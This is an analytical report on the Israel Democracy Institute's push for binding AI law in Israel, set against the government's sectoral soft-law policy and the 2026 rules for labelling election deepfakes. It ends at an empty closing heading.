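# The Israel Democracy Institute's campaign for binding AI rules in Israel

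## The Institute and the government policy it opposes

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI, or "the Institute") is an independent research and policy body in Jerusalem. Since 2022 it has pressed the state to pass binding AI legislation. Successive governments have preferred non-binding principles, which each regulator adapts to its own field. The disagreement began with the first draft of a national AI policy in 2022 and has since spread to the rules for the 2026 election.

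### The Institute and its methods

The Israel Democracy Institute was founded in 1991, according to its *Research, Data & Institutional Guide* (2026). Bernie Marcus, then chief executive of the American retailer Home Depot, helped found it, working with the former US secretary of state George Shultz and with Arye Carmon. The Institute writes in *Bernard (Bernie) Marcus, Founder and International Chair (1929-2024)* that Marcus had come to believe the main threat to Israel's survival was internal.

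Most of the Institute's named donors are American. *About IDI* ranks them in tiers without giving sums. The Marcus Foundation is the only donor in the top tier, and Joan and Irwin Jacobs, the Charles and Lynn Schusterman Family Foundation and the William Davidson Foundation rank below it. Several donors are anonymous. Israel's energy and environmental protection ministries are among the "institutional partners", so the Institute works with the state as well as criticising it. The Institute is a registered Israeli non-profit with an American affiliate, the IDI Foundation, according to the donation page *Online Contribution*. Yohanan Plesner is its president and Amir Elstein chairs its board.

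The Institute calls itself nonpartisan, but some on the Israeli right reject the label. An opinion piece from the news agency JNS, *How the Israel Democracy Institute abandoned both Israel and democracy*, accuses it of reversing its positions when they stopped being politically useful. The Institute is in open conflict with Benjamin Netanyahu's government over the courts. In its *Annual Report* (2025), Plesner and Elstein describe "renewed efforts to weaken the institutional checks on executive power". The AI dispute does not fit that conflict well, because the draft policy came out under Yair Lapid's government and the final version under Netanyahu's, and both governments preferred to do without an AI law.

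The Institute's researchers write a study, bring officials and experts together to debate it, and then take its proposals to people who can enact them. They send legal opinions to ministries and to committees of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, which examine bills in detail before the full house votes. In 2025 they gave opinions on a draft broadcasting bill and took part in the Knesset's deliberations. Ahead of the 2026 election they met political leaders, Knesset staff and representatives of the Central Elections Committee, which runs Knesset elections under a Supreme Court justice who rules on campaign complaints. They also make their case in op-eds and podcasts.

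The effect of this work is hard to measure from outside. Citations can be counted, and the Institute reports that the High Court cited its research three times in a September 2025 ruling on the appointment of the Civil Service Commissioner. The Institute also presents an amendment to a counterterrorism bill as following its "sustained engagement" in Knesset committees, but that link is an inference, and legislators may have had their own reasons.

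*Democracy in the Digital Age Program* describes the Institute's unit for AI, social media, surveillance and cybersecurity. One of the unit's stated aims is to "lay the foundations for AI policy in Israel". Its AI projects in 2025 included a study of how AI changes relations at work, based on surveys, interviews and role-play. Another project, with the Jewish relief organisation JDC, looked at how to protect children, older people, Arab citizens and the ultra-Orthodox.

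Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a senior fellow with a doctorate in law from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, heads the programme. According to the Institute's profile, *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*, she led a team from government, industry, academia and civil society that drafted a new privacy law in 2018–2019. Her book *Humans, Machines and the State: Towards Regulating A.I. in Israel* came out in July 2023, between the draft and the final version of the government's policy.

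### Three ways to regulate a credit score

Soft law means principles, guidance and voluntary standards that carry no legal penalty. Sectoral regulation means rules that each regulator makes for its own field, such as banking or health. These rules can be voluntary or binding. Horizontal legislation is one law that applies to AI in every field. The Israeli government chose sectoral regulation, using soft law where possible.

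Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants. The system has learned from past lending and marks down applicants from certain postcodes, which in practice means members of a minority. The bank refuses one applicant without explanation.

Under soft law, a ministry or the banking regulator could publish guidance advising banks to disclose such systems, test them for bias and explain refusals, but a bank would not be fined for ignoring it. The applicant could still rely on older laws. Legal 500, a legal directory whose guide to Israeli AI law runs to mid-2026, cites a 2000 statute against discrimination in products and services, which applies to decisions by algorithms as well as by clerks. The Privacy Protection Authority, the Justice Ministry body that enforces the Privacy Protection Law, could examine how the bank had used the applicant's data. But somebody would first have to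 suspect discrimination, and guidance alone gives the applicant no right to the explanation that might reveal it.

To make a binding sectoral rule, the banking regulator could put the same demands into a directive and enforce it with its existing powers over banks. Israel already regulates older technology this way, through a banking directive on information-technology risk. However, the directive would apply only within the banking regulator's field. It would not cover a landlord who bought the same software to screen tenants, and there might be no other regulator to write a rule for landlords.

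Horizontal legislation would close that gap. The Knesset could require tests and explanations of any system that scores people, whoever uses it, and give an authority the power to investigate and fine. The European Union took this approach in its AI Act, which the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* describes as cross-sectoral, with new enforcement powers for existing bodies and some new bodies. The drawback is that a single statute has to be general enough to cover loans, medical scans and driverless cars.

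Israel has so far relied on recommendations for AI in finance. A team from several ministries delivered its final report on the subject in December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the report advises that financial institutions should stay responsible for the AI systems they deploy, including those they buy from suppliers, and that high-risk uses, explainability and disclosure to customers deserve particular attention. If a regulator made this advice binding, it would address much of the applicant's complaint.

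### What the government adopted

In August 2021 the government put the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology in charge of AI policy, including regulation and ethics. The ministry published the first draft, a white paper, for public consultation on 17 November 2022. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel’s New AI Policy*, the ministry's position was that Israel did not need AI-specific legislation as of October 2022, and that the state would reconsider as the field developed.

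The final version appeared in December 2023 as Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology's *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the ministry prepared with the Ministry of Justice. It covers the private sector only. The ministry names seven problems: discrimination, missing human oversight, systems that nobody can explain, undisclosed use of AI, safety, accountability and privacy. It then recommends six ethical principles, which it adapted from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

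- AI should promote growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation.
- It should respect the rule of law, fundamental rights, human dignity and privacy.
- Those who develop and use it should consider the risk of bias, and also its potential to promote equality.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system or when one helps to decide about them, and should receive an understandable explanation.
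- Systems should be reliable and secure throughout their life.
- Developers, operators and users should answer for the proper functioning of their systems.

The fourth principle covers the refused borrower's case, but it applies only "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases", and the ministry allows for technical limits and intellectual property. The ministry also states that the principles bind neither regulators nor organisations, and that they should not serve as a tool for legal interpretation. Principles can be non-binding without that last restriction. A court that honoured it could not even use the explanation principle to interpret an older statute. The Israel Tech Policy Institute makes the smaller criticism that the first item looks more like an economic goal than an ethical principle.

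The ministry advises each regulator to map how the firms it oversees use AI, judge whether there is a concrete need for rules, and fit any rule to the risk of the particular use. It wants regulators to proceed step by step, with pilots and "sandboxes" (supervised trials of new systems), to prefer voluntary tools where these are enough, and to stay close to the approach of leading countries. The ministry prefers this approach to broad horizontal legislation but does not rule such legislation out. It says the state should periodically reassess the need for it, especially for problems that several sectors share. The ministry's English summary of the policy includes no date for that review and no threshold for deciding whether legislation is needed.

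Under the policy, an AI Policy Coordination Center would advise regulators, reduce overlaps between them, monitor the policy, represent Israel abroad and publish tools for managing risk. A steering committee of senior officials would oversee it. IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, pointed out in an analysis of the policy that the center would make no decisions and enforce nothing, and that existing regulators would keep the powers they had. IAPP also doubted that most of those regulators, except perhaps the privacy regulator, had the skills to write AI guidance. When the Israel Tech Policy Institute reviewed the plan soon after its adoption, the state had barely begun to staff the center and had not yet allocated the money it needed.

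### The government's reasons

The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology argued for waiting because of uncertainty about AI, whose applications were multiplying and whose risks varied widely. It wanted rules that could develop along with the technology. It also thought that contract, tort, consumer and privacy law already covered some of the issues, and that legislators should step in where those laws missed a new problem or produced a bad result.

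The ministry also feared harming innovation, and warned that broad duties to explain AI decisions could be technically complex and expensive. This worry carries unusual weight in Israel, where high technology contributes 18% of GDP and half of all exports, according to figures cited by IAPP. IAPP reports that the government also considered statutes rigid, foreign rules were still changing, and Israeli companies might have to obey a local law that did not match the rules in any of their export markets.

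That argument works better for exporters than for everyone else. IAPP itself expected foreign clients' contracts to do more for responsible AI in Israel than the government's policy would. If so, an Israeli firm selling credit software in Europe will have to meet demanding standards anyway, and a compatible Israeli law would add little to its burden. An Israeli lender building a system for Israeli borrowers faces no such pressure, so the lack of a local law matters most in cases like this.

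Israel's approach closely resembles Britain's. According to White & Case, the United Kingdom declined to legislate early and told existing regulators to apply five AI principles in their own fields, with no new legal duties. Businesses deal with regulators they already know, but regulators may interpret the same principle differently, which is the risk that Israel's coordination center was meant to reduce. In its English summary, the Israeli ministry credits the OECD's recommendations and "leading countries" but does not name Britain, so it is safer to treat the British model as a parallel than as a declared source.

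The Israel Tech Policy Institute adds a reason that ministers had less cause to publicize, which is that Israeli governments find it hard to pass innovative legislation quickly. Reform of the privacy law, for example, had been under way since 2011 through narrow amendments. On this account, the government relied on soft law partly because binding legislation was hard to pass. The Israel Democracy Institute answered the official reasons in its 2022 opinion on the draft, which the next section covers.

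### From rules to computing power, 2024–2026

The government has kept the policy but turned its attention elsewhere. In September 2025 it set up a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office under Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general. On 16 June 2026 the cabinet approved a national AI programme. Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) lists its main provisions, which concern computing infrastructure, a quantum computer, international alliances, training and the labour market. The target for computing is 100,000 processors.

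The programme has also drawn criticism as industrial policy. *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, an August 2026 analysis from the business daily Globes that ran in The Jerusalem Post, called it "extremely modest" and noted that it had no itemised budget. An earlier plan, by a committee under Jacob Nagel, had envisaged 25 billion shekels over five years.

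In November 2026 Askal called for AI that people can trust, "with clear responsibility for how it operates and its results". But i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026) also reports that a new national institute for applied AI is to take up ten practical challenges a year and identify the main barrier to each, which may be data, technology, process or regulation itself.

The government has continued to add rules, mostly piecemeal. Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, though signing alone does not bind it to the treaty. The Privacy Protection Authority published a draft guideline in April 2025 on how the privacy law applies to AI systems, and a guide in February 2026 to techniques for protecting personal data in them. In May 2026, the National Digital Directorate issued a guide for the public sector, which the 2023 policy had left out, that calls for active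 human intervention.

The firmest new rule came from the Supreme Court. In a March 2026 case involving the municipality of Ramat Gan, the court held, according to Legal 500, that relying on AI output without human checking amounts to professional negligence or an administrative flaw. It also barred authorities from handing their discretion to automated systems where individual rights are at stake. The government can fairly cite the ruling as support for its view that existing law can cover new technology. However, courts issue such rulings only after harm has occurred and someone has sued.

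Israel still has no general AI law at the end of 2026. Legal 500's guide reported no binding AI regulation of any kind and expected no comprehensive statute within the following twelve months. The first point was soon out of date, because a duty to label digitally made election material became law in 2026. The Knesset's Constitution Committee had begun to debate that duty by 29 June, as Gabay (2026) reported in *המהפכה שתשנה את הבחירות* ("The revolution that will change the elections").

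## The 2022 opinion: why the Institute wants legislation

The Institute answered the draft policy on 24 December 2022 with a legal opinion, which it sent to lawyers at the innovation and justice ministries. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, Ori Freiman, Gadi Perl and Amir Cahane signed it. They represented the Institute, the Federmann Center (a cybersecurity research centre at the Hebrew University) and the Digital Society Lab at McMaster University in Canada. The consultation had begun on 30 October, the date on the minister's covering letter, though some accounts wrongly give 17 November.

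The four researchers praised the draft as thorough professional work and mostly left its ethical principles alone, but they objected to stopping at principles. By late 2022, they wrote, the debate abroad had moved from ethics to bills, so a country that published only ethical principles would start behind. They also warned that voluntary principles without supervision could become a "fig leaf", because the state would acknowledge a problem without giving anyone the legal means to deal with it. Lagging behind other countries is not a harm in itself, so the case for a statute depends on the more specific arguments that follow.

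### Voluntary rules and commercial interest

Companies have their own reasons to follow some of the draft's principles. A firm that wants to sell a stable product will care about reliability whether or not a ministry recommends it. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues argued that fairness is different, because a company whose credit-scoring system is a "black box" has little commercial reason to look inside, even though the system can discriminate between customers on forbidden grounds. Their discussion of black boxes drew on *A Model for Creating Algorithmic Transparency* (title translated from Hebrew), a study that Perl and Shwartz Altshuler had written for the Institute the same year.

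Their main example was facial recognition. In 2020 several large companies, including Microsoft and IBM, announced that they would stop selling the technology to police or leave the market altogether. Clearview AI, a smaller company whose business depended on the technology, kept selling it. In 2021 BuzzFeed News found that police in at least 24 countries had used its product. The researchers also worried about "ethics washing", in which an industry encourages lofty discussion of ethics to delay effective regulation.

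The Clearview example shows that a voluntary pause fails when one determined seller ignores it, but whether it supports a general AI law is less clear. Clearview's customers were police forces, and a short statute forbidding police to buy such systems would have covered those sales.

The credit example supports the Institute's case more strongly, because existing law against discrimination is little help to the refused borrower if nobody can detect the discrimination. Galit Wellner, an adviser to the innovation ministry's own forum on AI regulation, said in a Calcalist interview, *The state is responsible for protecting citizens from AI*, that "we have almost no tools to prove the harms of artificial intelligence". Wellner concluded that the state had to protect its citizens through regulation.

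Finance also offers a test of the government's alternative, soft sectoral rules. They were slow to arrive, although one of their attractions is that they should be faster than statutes. The state set up its team on AI in finance at the end of 2022, according to the business daily Calcalist, so the team took about three years to reach its final recommendations of December 2025. The law firm Barnea Lande reported that the team's interim report proposed flexible tools such as administrative directives and gave financial firms discretion to regulate themselves. The rules therefore still relied partly on the firms' goodwill, which the Institute distrusted.

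### Red lines and sandboxes

The researchers used "red lines" to mean uses of AI that the law forbids outright, because they do grave harm to rights or because the technology is not yet mature enough. They gave the example of systems that purportedly read people's emotions, because the British information commissioner had just warned organisations about them. They also pointed out that other governments were already drawing such lines. The EU's draft AI Act listed prohibited systems. A bill in the US Congress would have barred federal bodies from using biometric systems unless a statute expressly allowed it, and Chinese draft rules restricted recommendation algorithms that encourage addiction, especially among minors.

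The ministry had given uncertainty as its reason to wait, but the Institute saw it as a reason to act early. It argued that the state could ban a doubtful use temporarily and lift the ban once the risks became clearer. Waiting leaves the risk with the people whom an untested system judges until a regulator acts, while an early ban shifts the burden to developers and delays some harmless or useful products. The opinion doesn't estimate how much harm those delays would do, which is a real gap given how much Israel's economy depends on high technology.

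The researchers worried that the state would never hold a debate about red lines unless it first declared that it was heading towards binding rules. The debate itself does not require a statute, and they accepted that it could start from the draft's ethical principles.

Their point about sandboxes is weaker. A sandbox attracts companies because the regulator relaxes some rules during a trial, and they argued that without a law there is little to relax. That is true of the landlord's tenant-screening software, which no AI rule covers. But banks and medical device makers already work under binding rules that their regulators could suspend for a trial.

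### Israel as a "backyard"

If Europe bans a practice and Israel does not, developers may move it to Israel, making the country what the researchers called a "backyard" for testing technology. They cited a 2022 study by Ofran and Yom-Tov, who found that new data-protection laws in the EU and California were associated with a shift of clinical trials to countries with weaker protections. They also pointed to Israel's binary-options industry, which sold a kind of financial bet to investors abroad until the Knesset made the business a crime.

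These are analogies, and the opinion names no AI developer that had moved to Israel to escape a foreign ban. The binary-options case supports legislation, but it is also evidence that a narrow law can be enough, because the Knesset ended that trade with a narrow prohibition, without needing a general law on financial technology.

The researchers had a better answer to the fear that an Israeli law would burden exporters, who must meet foreign standards anyway. They argued that Israelis judged by locally built systems deserve at least as much protection as foreign customers. A similar disparity had just come up in privacy law. In 2022 the Privacy Protection Authority considered special duties for personal data from the EU, to satisfy European requirements. Europeans' data in Israel would then have been better protected than Israelis' own.

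Changes in European law since then have weakened part of the argument. The Institute asked Israel to copy at least the prohibitions in the draft AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on "high-risk" systems. *A Guide for the Adoption of New Technologies by Local Government* (Shwartz Altshuler and Perl, 2024) includes credit scoring in this category. Such a delay would narrow the gap in protection between European and Israeli borrowers, at least temporarily. The proposal also supports the ministry's view that foreign rules were still too unsettled to copy. It does not affect the Institute's minimum demand, which concerned the prohibitions.

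That minimum would do less to stop companies from moving than the word "backyard" suggests. The draft Act did forbid some commercial practices, such as systems that use subliminal techniques to exploit human weakness, but the two prohibitions the Institute singled out restrain the state. They cover real-time biometric identification for law enforcement and social scoring by or for public authorities.

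### The public sector, privacy and security

The government's draft covered only the private sector. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues objected that Israeli authorities already used learning systems, and that such systems could affect decisions on welfare benefits, taxes and policing. They also thought the public and private sectors were too entangled to regulate separately. The state pays for some private development through its Innovation Authority, and when it writes a standard into a tender, suppliers have a reason to adopt that standard in everything they sell.

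The government's reasons for caution are weak here, because a fear of driving away start-ups has little bearing on how a welfare office should decide who gets an allowance. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute, a separate government committee was to make recommendations for the public service, so the ministry did not dismiss the issue. But the National Digital Directorate's guide for public bodies appeared only in May 2026, more than three years after the opinion.

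The researchers' last objection was to the ministry's claim that existing law could cover much of what AI regulation required. AI overlaps with privacy, cybersecurity, competition, consumer protection and the supervision of elections. They argued that Israel had neglected its privacy and cyber law and could not make progress on AI while ignoring that failure. They wrote that existing law also tended to exempt the security services. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the state had used counterterrorism surveillance for civilian purposes, and the researchers saw a temptation to go further and use AI to score each citizen's risk of infection. They warned that if an AI law included broad security exemptions, systems it banned elsewhere could later spread from the security services to civilian use.

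This is a good reply to the ministry, because old laws can only cover new technology if somebody keeps them up to date. But it also gives the government a way to avoid passing an AI law, because if outdated statutes are the problem, the Knesset could update them one by one instead.

### The demands, and a rival proposal

The Institute allowed for that possibility. Its demands were these:

- Israel should combine horizontal legislation with sectoral rules, and use soft law only as a bridge while it drafts the statute.
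- The law should contain at least the prohibitions in the draft EU AI Act. Exceptions should serve national security alone, and only security agencies should use them, proportionately and according to need.
- The Justice Ministry should lead the work, because the innovation ministry exists to promote industry.
- Even without a general AI law, the government should start at once to update the copyright law, the Privacy Protection Law, the Evidence Ordinance and the procurement law, to a fixed timetable.

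Under the fallback in the last item, the revised statutes would settle, for example, who owns a work that AI produced, when customers must be told that a product is a machine, and what data a ministry's software may collect.

The researchers listed what a legislature could require in the horizontal law. Companies would disclose how their systems reach decisions about consumers. Systems would identify themselves when they talk to people, and publishers would label AI-generated images, video and text. The 2026 election rules included a narrower version of this labeling requirement. The list also includes a register of all AI systems, whatever their risk, which would cover spam filters as well as credit scores. Such a register fits poorly with the risk-based approach the same researchers recommended a few pages earlier.

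They also wanted sectoral rules, because a banking or health regulator understands its own field and can write more precise requirements. But they argued that sectoral rules alone would leave gaps like the landlord's, place contradictory demands on the same technology, and entrench the differences in technical skill between authorities.

Another reply to the consultation identified many of the same problems but rejected the proposed solution. The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, wrote it with the Federmann Center, whose name appears on both replies. Tachlith called the decision against an economy-wide law "rational and understandable", and thought such a law would significantly harm local industry. It still expected the government's plan to produce overlaps in some areas and "black holes" in others, especially for general-purpose AI, which falls under no single regulator.

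Tachlith proposed a national regulator with authority over the sectoral ones. This "regulator of regulators" would issue binding guidance and hear complaints from people harmed by a sectoral decision. All regulators would follow one method, which Tachlith took from the legal scholars Crootof and Ard. If a clinic installed a machine that reads scans, for example, officials would first identify the legal uncertainties: whether the rules for medical equipment apply to the machine, whether applying them would still serve their purpose, and whether the health ministry has the competence and authority to decide. They would then choose a provisional response, normally to permit the machine, but to restrict or even ban it if the known risk was significant. Finally, they would extend existing law to cover the machine, write new rules or create a new regime.

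Tachlith thus made permission the default, with two exceptions. A regulator should consider binding rules early if a system has an immediate and significant effect on human rights, or if waiting would make later regulation ineffective. It cited social media as a cautionary example. Platforms built their content filters with almost no regulation, and by the time legislators wanted to intervene, it was very hard to make the companies change.

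The two proposals are fairly close on the cases that worry the Institute most. A national regulator with binding powers would presumably need a statute too, and Tachlith's own model was a draft cyber law from 2018. The proposals differ over the AI uses that neither side can yet classify. Tachlith's plan is easier to defend against the charge of harming industry, while the Institute's would give individuals, such as the refused borrower, rights that do not depend on how active a regulator is.

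### What reached the final policy and the Knesset

Ofir Akunis, then the innovation minister, endorsed the final policy on 13 December 2023, according to IAPP's *Proactive caution*. The government kept the draft's position on the two central questions, putting off a horizontal AI law and leaving out the public sector.

The Justice Ministry did not take over either, as the director general of the innovation ministry was to chair the new coordination center's steering committee. The Israel Tech Policy Institute lists a deputy attorney general and the head of the Privacy Protection Authority among the committee's members. Their inclusion addresses a small part of the Israel Democracy Institute's complaint that the government was treating AI separately from privacy.

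The final policy also recommends a single risk-management tool, which is voluntary for regulators and companies. It resembles Tachlith's common method and the Institute's request for a way to examine risks at every stage from data collection to use. The policy also aims to stay close to leading countries, a principle that Legal 500's *Israel Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists as "international interoperability". The government had already put that principle in the 2022 draft, so the Institute cannot take credit for it, although it might look like an answer to the "backyard" argument.

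The Institute's argument for legislation gained some outside support. The Israel Tech Policy Institute found a flexible framework workable for the time being, but wrote that Israel should not rely on it long term and should pursue legislation, as other leading economies were doing.

Roy Goldschmidt (2023), of the Knesset's research centre, summarised the opinion that June in a briefing paper for the Science and Technology Committee. He reported that the Institute considered soft law out of step with developments abroad, and that it criticised both the omission of the public sector and the separation of AI from privacy and cyber law.

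There is less evidence that anyone from the Institute appeared in person to discuss general AI policy. The State Control Committee discussed Israel's national preparedness for AI on 9 December 2024. The attendance list in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 164 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2024) (protocol 164) includes nobody from the Institute, though it carries a warning that names may be missing. The committee's chair, Mickey Levy, complained that no government body had overall responsibility for AI and that Israel was stuck in the mud.

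### The book and the questionnaire

In July 2023 the Institute expanded on its proposal in *Human, Machine, State* (Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler, 2023), which recommends a dedicated AI regulator. For at least the next few years, until the field stabilises, the regulator would be a unit inside the Regulatory Authority, an existing government body that works on the quality of regulation. This brought the Institute closer to Tachlith, because the 2022 opinion had focused on rules, with little detail on who would administer them.

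The book also gives a two-part test of risk. An assessor first asks how dangerous a system could be when it does what its designers intended, and then how likely it is to cause harm outside that role. A face-recognition camera that works perfectly can still be dangerous if someone misuses it, and a harmless-looking chatbot may do things nobody planned. Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler repeat the opinion's fallback, but extend it to competition and consumer protection law and want officials to be required to make the updates.

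A year later the Institute turned to the public bodies that the government's policy had left out, in a guide by Shwartz Altshuler and Perl. Its English title refers to local government, but the guide also covers ministries and police. It grew out of three failures and one success. American schools had used software to rate teachers, which led to unlawful dismissals. Israeli police had used the Pegasus spyware to break into suspects' phones, and a system at Ben Gurion Airport had picked out travellers as suspected drug smugglers for body searches. The success was a Dutch introduction of face recognition. Shwartz Altshuler and Perl found that in the failures, officials had treated a new power as a mere upgrade and rushed it into use, and the lawyers who approved it did not understand what it could do. They found no corruption.

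Their remedy begins with a "risk and disruption questionnaire", which the unit that wants the technology fills in with the procurement staff. Shwartz Altshuler (2024) published a questionnaire for this purpose on 1 December. According to the guide, it should cover six matters:

- whether the technology gives the authority a power that it did not have before;
- whether it changes who makes a decision, even if it only makes recommendations;
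- which human rights it could affect, and how severely;
- whether the authority can explain or statistically validate the results, defend them in court and let people challenge them;
- which groups it will affect most, and whether any of them have special legal protection;
- what happened when other Israeli authorities or other democracies used it.

If the answers worry the authority's legal advisers, the authority must convene a forum of outside experts and officials, including the Privacy Protection Authority. The forum cannot veto the purchase, but the authority must give written reasons for rejecting any of its comments. A second check follows before full deployment, usually in a pilot, and a third about a year later. Shwartz Altshuler and Perl took the idea of a questionnaire partly from the Canadian government, whose version is used only once per system and only for systems that involve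 AI.

The guide acknowledges that three rounds of checks could slow the state down, and proposes strict deadlines. It also argues that skipping the checks can do more harm than the delay. When the Pegasus affair became public, the police had to stop using the spyware, and law-enforcement officials then complained that they were struggling to respond to threats. But the guide is itself soft law, so no authority has to use it. A police force eager for a new capability has much the same motive to skip the questionnaire as a lender has to skip a test for bias.

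## Election deepfakes: from a proposed ban to a labelling law

In January 2026 Likud, Netanyahu's party, posted a fabricated image on its official social media accounts. The image showed Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister and now a rival candidate, and Yair Lapid beside members of the Arab parties, as if they had all agreed to work together. Bennett's campaign complained to the police, and Lapid's campaign wrote to Justice Noam Sohlberg, who chairs the Central Elections Committee.

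The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda* called these complaints largely symbolic. It proposed a complete ban on campaign material that uses AI to depict political rivals. Section 13 of the Propaganda Law, the 1959 statute on campaign material, already forbids one party's campaign to interfere unfairly with another's, so the ban could rest on it without new legislation. The Institute doubted that the Knesset would pass a new law in time. Shwartz Altshuler had predicted the same in Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI’s potential to disrupt Israel’s next election* (2025), reasoning that the coalition had no motive to act and that courts usually postpone changes to election law until after the next vote.

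The op-ed also expressed doubt about labels, because a generic notice that AI created an image does not tell viewers whether the false part is the background or the people.

The proposed ban was simple but crude, because it depended on whether AI made the content and whom it showed, regardless of whether it deceived anyone. It would have banned an AI-drawn cartoon of Bennett as a chicken but allowed the same cartoon if a person drew it.

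Sohlberg ruled differently. On 29 January he dismissed a first petition from Bennett's party, which had not given Likud prior notice, but he upheld a second on 12 February. According to the law firm S. Horowitz's *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, he reasoned that a realistic fabrication breached Section 13 whatever software produced it, so it did not matter that nobody had shown that AI made the image. He added that voters might well not have been deceived if Likud had clearly marked the image as unreal. He refused to order a published correction, partly because it would revive the story, and left any general labelling duty to the legislature. Likud had to remove the image and pay 8,500 shekels in costs, Israel National News reported.

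The Institute got part of what it wanted, since Section 13 now covered fabricated pictures of rivals. But Sohlberg's test was whether a picture was deceptive, so a clear label might be a defence.

### The opinion of 21 June

The Institute was wary of changing election law so close to a vote. In *Safeguarding the Integrity of the 26th Knesset Elections*, Shapira and Lurie (2026) counted deepfakes and foreign influence campaigns among the main dangers. They thought digital propaganda needed legislation, but opposed amendments before this election, with exceptions such as necessary changes that had broad agreement.

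By June the Knesset was considering a bill of special provisions for the election, which included a labelling duty. Shwartz Altshuler, Lurie, Shapira and Noa Geshen responded in an opinion for the Constitution Committee on 21 June. They accepted the late timing, partly because they understood that the election committee's professional staff supported the bill. They described broad agreement as customary but not the only condition, a somewhat looser standard than in January.

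In the opinion, the researchers called labels vital, at least for parties and candidates during elections, and no longer asked for a ban. They stressed that labels leave campaigns free to use AI and to say what they like.

Under the bill, anyone publishing election propaganda would have to disclose if it was digitally created or substantially altered. The duty would apply if the material showed a person, place, event, document or object in a way that could be mistaken for an original recording. The researchers thought this duty was too broad and vague to enforce.

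Their first complaint was that the bill defined "digital means" as software that can create, edit, change or translate content, which would cover a document a person typed in Word. They wanted to limit the duty to AI systems. The Word example is overstated, because a typed leaflet rarely passes for a recording and so would usually fail the bill's second condition. Their proposed limit had a more serious flaw, because it might have excluded the January Likud image that started the dispute, which nobody had shown was made with AI.

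Their argument about who should carry the duty was stronger. The Propaganda Law does not define "election propaganda", so the chair would have to decide what it meant case by case, and the duty could apply to people who innocently shared a clip. The researchers preferred "election ad", a term the Knesset had defined in 2022. It covers propaganda by or for candidates, parties and organisations active in the election, and any propaganda published for payment. Using this term would exempt ordinary users but still cover a party that ordered a video for someone else to post.

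They also wanted the file's metadata to identify the content as AI-generated and record the tool and time of creation. Software could then find synthetic ads even if someone cropped out the visible label, provided the metadata survived copying. A swapped face or an invented event would need a label, but translation, lighting corrections and the removal of background noise would not.

### The evidence for labels

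The researchers argued that voters can no longer rely on their own eyes and ears. They cited Frank and colleagues (2023), who tested about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China on text, images and voices. Participants often did little better than guessing. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) found that people often recognised synthetic images only 52–54% of the time. In another experiment, listeners caught about 73% of fake voice recordings, although the experimenters had warned them and played them examples. Stefkovics and Gere (2026) found that people in 27 European countries could barely distinguish AI-written news items from human-written ones.

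The opinion infers that voters will do even worse in a family WhatsApp group, where nobody has told them to look for fakes. This is plausible, but the experiments measured whether people could tell how something was made, and voters can also consider whether a political scene is likely. None of the four results concerns video, the format involved in most of the later disputes. Yuval Dror, a former dean of media studies, told Jewish Insider that people usually recognise AI video and that he worried more about text.

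The researchers acknowledge in their opinion that several recent studies, including Gallegos and colleagues (2026), found that labels do not necessarily make AI content less persuasive. They reply that the purpose of a label is transparency. Voters are entitled to know what they are looking at, even if it still persuades them, and a disclosure rule gives journalists and rivals a standard to hold parties to.

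This is a fair answer for an AI-written argument, which may be sound whoever wrote it. It works less well for a fabricated handshake, which persuades by posing as evidence. If voters still think worse of a candidate after reading the label, they have learned that the scene is fake but the harm remains. But a finding about persuasive messages may not apply to faked events, because a label saying that an event never happened undermines the content more than one saying that a machine wrote it. The Institute's case would be stronger with a test of labels on fabricated political scenes.

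The researchers also expected labels to limit the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Labels on party material can help only a little, because a politician can still claim that someone else forged an unlabelled recording.

### Four versions of the duty

Eitan Ginzburg, a Knesset member from the National Unity party, had introduced a private bill on 11 May, six weeks before the Institute's opinion. The Knesset instead legislated through the special election bill, and after it became law, Sohlberg issued rules under its Section 2A2 on 26 July. *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes those rules, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI* adds some details.

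| | Ginzburg's bill | Institute's wording | Section 2A2 | Chair's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | AI systems | Digital means, including AI | Digital means, including AI |
| Material | Election ads, as defined in 2022 | Election ads, as defined in 2022 | Election campaign publications | Election campaign publications |
| Trigger | AI created or substantially changed the content, and a reasonable person might not realise | The same | Creation or substantial alteration that people could mistake for authentic content | The same |
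| Label | Clear and prominent | Clear, prominent, suited to the medium and machine-readable | A disclosure, with details left to the chair | A written notice or one of two symbols, with minimum sizes |
| Enforcement | Longer prison terms, higher fines and immediate removal orders | No new penalties | Failure to disclose may break the law | Anyone who follows the rules is presumed to comply |

The Knesset therefore rejected the Institute's main proposed change to the definition, and the February ruling suggests that the Knesset was right to do so. The chair's rules are closer to the Institute's advice. A video must show its notice from beginning to end, in letters at least 5% of the screen's height or width, whichever is greater. Audio must have a spoken notice at the beginning and end. Written notices must contrast strongly with a plain background and be in the same language as the content.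 Ravia and Hammer do not mention a machine-readable mark.

The rules also partly meet the Institute's January objection to generic labels, because a written notice can identify which part is artificial. But a party can use a symbol instead. One symbol marks content that is wholly or mostly generated and the other marks content that someone has materially altered, so a viewer of an altered image still would not know which figure was false.

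### Did the Institute secure the law?

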